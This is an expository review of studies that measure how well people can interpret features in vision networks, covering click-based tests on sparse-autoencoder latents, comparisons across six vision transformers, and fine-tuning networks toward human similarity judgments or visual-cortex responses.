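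Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the images that activate a neuron most strongly with images from the middle of its range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. Participants should have been guessing, but they still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could presumably rule out the wrong answer because it resembled the images that activate the neuron least.

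ResNet-50 had originally scored 83 per cent and the transformer 80. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores and conclude that the transformer is the more interpretable of the two. That reversal depends on using subtraction, because both networks cover just under 60 per cent of the distance from their baseline to a perfect score. The control still shows that the raw scores can't rank networks that differ by only a few points.

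### Clicking where a feature should appear

Colin and colleagues designed a task without a wrong image to rule out. They trained a TopK SAE with ten latents per neuron on the last layer of each network, and a simple classifier on the same layer. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs of different kinds of things, they selected the three latents that contributed most to its classification, which gave 1,677 trials per network.

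In each trial, a participant sees three hints about a latent: a synthetic image optimised to excite it, nine photographs that excite it strongly, and heatmaps that mark where it is active in them. The participant then clicks on the place in a new photograph where the latent should be active. The researchers score the click against a heatmap of that photograph. Let p be the share of pixels with a heatmap value no higher than the clicked one, and m the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

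0.5 + 0.5(p − m) ÷ (1 − m) if p is at least m, and 0.5p ÷ m otherwise.

If the click beats 90 per cent of the pixels and the average beats 60 per cent, the score is 0.875. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the share of pixels that the average beats. In this example, that is 0.45. For a feature concentrated in a small spot, m might be 0.8 and the random score 0.35, so the formula doesn't favour concentrated features.

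However, a participant who always clicked on the main object might do better than chance without understanding the latent. The researchers chose latents that matter for recognising what a photograph shows, so many of them are presumably active on that object. The instructions did warn that the target might be something else. Repeating the task with uninformative hints, as Colin and colleagues did with the older task, would show how much clicking on the main object helps.

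A latent can also score highly without being monosemantic, because the task measures whether people can predict a feature. If a latent is active on both eyes and wheels, and the nine photographs include examples of each, a participant could learn both and click on the eye in a picture of a dog.

### Six networks compared

*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a 2026 conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, analysed clicks from 228 people for six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

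The researchers also measured how often each network agreed with two kinds of human similarity judgment. Fine-grained judgments, from the NIGHTS dataset, concern small visual differences between images. Coarse-grained judgments, collected by Hebart and colleagues, are choices of the odd one out among different objects. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Median click score | ImageNet accuracy | Fine-grained agreement | Coarse-grained agreement |
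|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 78.2 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 78.2 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 83.9 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 80.0 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. ViT-S scored about the same as CLIP and DINOv3, so the claim that foundation models are less interpretable depends largely on ViT-B.

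The ranking also depends on the heatmaps. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports scores for the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method. ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 reached 72.4 and CLIP 72.2, while ViT-S fell to 69.2. Colin and colleagues say that the broad order survives, which is fair for DINOv2 and SigLIP, whose scores stayed low. But ViT-B's lead over the next best network shrank from about six points to just over one, and ViT-S, the smaller label-trained network, dropped below two foundation models, DINOv3 and CLIP.

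The SAEs could also contribute to the differences. They captured 72 per cent of the variance in ViT-B's activity, compared with 90 per cent for SigLIP. Pach and colleagues found that SAEs that reconstruct more of CLIP's activity have latents that are less monosemantic on average, so ViT-B's features may look clearer partly because its SAE left out more of the activity that is hard to interpret. Random seeds seem to matter less. Depending on the network, 50 to 84 per cent of latents had a reasonably similar counterpart in a second SAE, and restricting the analysis to these latents changed no network's score by more than 3.3 points.

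A second test asked people to describe latents in their own words. The two tests had 377 participants in total. Different people's descriptions of the same latent were most alike for ViT-B, with an average similarity of 0.519 as measured with a language model, and least alike for DINOv2, at 0.433. Yet people were most confident about DINOv2's latents, at 3.68 out of 5. A researcher who browses top images and concludes that a network's features are clear can apparently be wrong.

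### Which human-like properties go with clear features

Across the six networks, click scores correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.41 with fine-grained agreement and 0.84 with coarse-grained agreement. Only the last correlation was statistically significant. Colin and colleagues conclude that features are easier to understand in networks that organise images by meaning as people do.

The correlation comes from only six networks, so a few more could easily change it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* presents the 0.84 as a rank correlation, but the published scores give that value only for an ordinary correlation. The rank correlation is 0.77, which is not significant. With a second set of coarse-grained judgments, the reported correlation was 0.71, also not significant. The direction is still plausible and agrees with how people described the latents.

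A network can also be human-like by relying on the same parts of an image as people do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that accurate classifiers have become worse at this. The network that best matched people reached only 38 per cent of the agreement between people, and the most accurate one, at 85.8 per cent on ImageNet, reached 22 per cent. In the six-network comparison, this kind of similarity was almost unrelated to click scores (a correlation of 0.14), so a network can rely on the same regions as people and still represent them in ways people can't understand.

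Locality, a measure of how concentrated a latent's heatmaps are, was the best predictor of click scores, though it doesn't depend on human judgments. It correlated at 0.91 with click scores and 0.82 with how well people's descriptions agreed. Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between concentrated activity and interpretability among single neurons. Their task didn't require people to locate features, and they compared neurons rather than averages over whole networks, so the findings don't strictly conflict. But concentration may help people use heatmaps more than it helps them understand features in general.

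### Tuning a network to human judgments

Networks trained differently differ in many ways, so a better test is to change one network and compare it with the original. In their workshop paper, Colin and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on the NIGHTS judgments. This tuning moves the network's representations of two images closer together when people find the images alike. The analysis included 119 of the 162 participants.

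| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with NIGHTS | Median click score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.0% | 86.8% | 71.2% |
| DINOv3 | 83.9% | 87.8% | 78.1% |
| DINOv2, tuned to people | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.8% |

The tuned network scored significantly higher than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other. This is the most direct evidence that making a network more human-like can make its features easier to understand. However, the tuning lowered accuracy by seven percentage points. The tuned network's latents also looked more concentrated and less visually rich to the researchers who inspected them.

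The result is hard to reconcile with the comparison of six networks, in which agreement with fine-grained judgments, the kind NIGHTS contains, did not predict click scores. The six networks' fine-grained agreement may have varied too little to reveal a relationship. It ranged only from 83.5 to 87.8 per cent, and tuning raised it far beyond that. Alternatively, tuning may have improved something else, such as locality or coarse-grained agreement, which the workshop paper doesn't report for the tuned network.

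The gain may also have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the human judgments. Fine-tuning on any narrow task might remove detail from a network and leave simpler features. Researchers could test this by tuning another copy of DINOv2 on the same images with the judgments shuffled. If its click score rose as much, the human judgments would explain little of the gain. A high score doesn't require similarity judgments, since ViT-B reached 86.0 without any.

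### Tuning a network to visual cortex

Similarity to brain responses has been tested on a much smaller scale. *Towards Behavioral-Alignment via Representation Alignment* (Pogoncheff, 2024) describes an independent project done over four weeks for an AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact. Pogoncheff trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned a copy to predict the V4 responses in part of the NSD data. The fine-tuning also trained the copy to match the original network's outputs, to preserve its ability to classify.

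Pogoncheff scored the features with Klindt and colleagues' interpretability index instead of human judges. This version of the index measures how different a neuron's top images look, so a lower score is better. The average score fell from 0.354 to 0.322, or about 0.7 standard deviations across neurons. Classification accuracy fell from 93.25 to 87.43 per cent.

The improvement was statistically significant, but the test treated the neurons of a single pair of networks as separate observations. It can therefore show that these two networks differ, but not that tuning to the brain usually has this effect, and Pogoncheff acknowledges that the result could be luck. The tuning also introduced new photographs along with the brain data, and the write-up doesn't report how well the tuned network predicted V4. Tuning a copy on the same photographs with shuffled scans would show whether the brain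 responses caused the improvement. The index is also a doubtful measure here, because it agreed best with people in early layers and Pogoncheff applied it to the last block of layers.

Newer models could support a stronger test. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv3 networks that differ systematically in architecture, training and data, to find out what makes them resemble the brain. Running the click task on these networks would show whether the more brain-like ones also have clearer latents. *Linking neural representations to behavior with a unified model of human vision* describes NeuroMap, a vision transformer trained to match both fMRI responses and human similarity judgments. Comparing versions of NeuroMap trained on only one of the two, or on shuffled data, would separate the effect of resembling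 the brain from that of judging similarity as people do.
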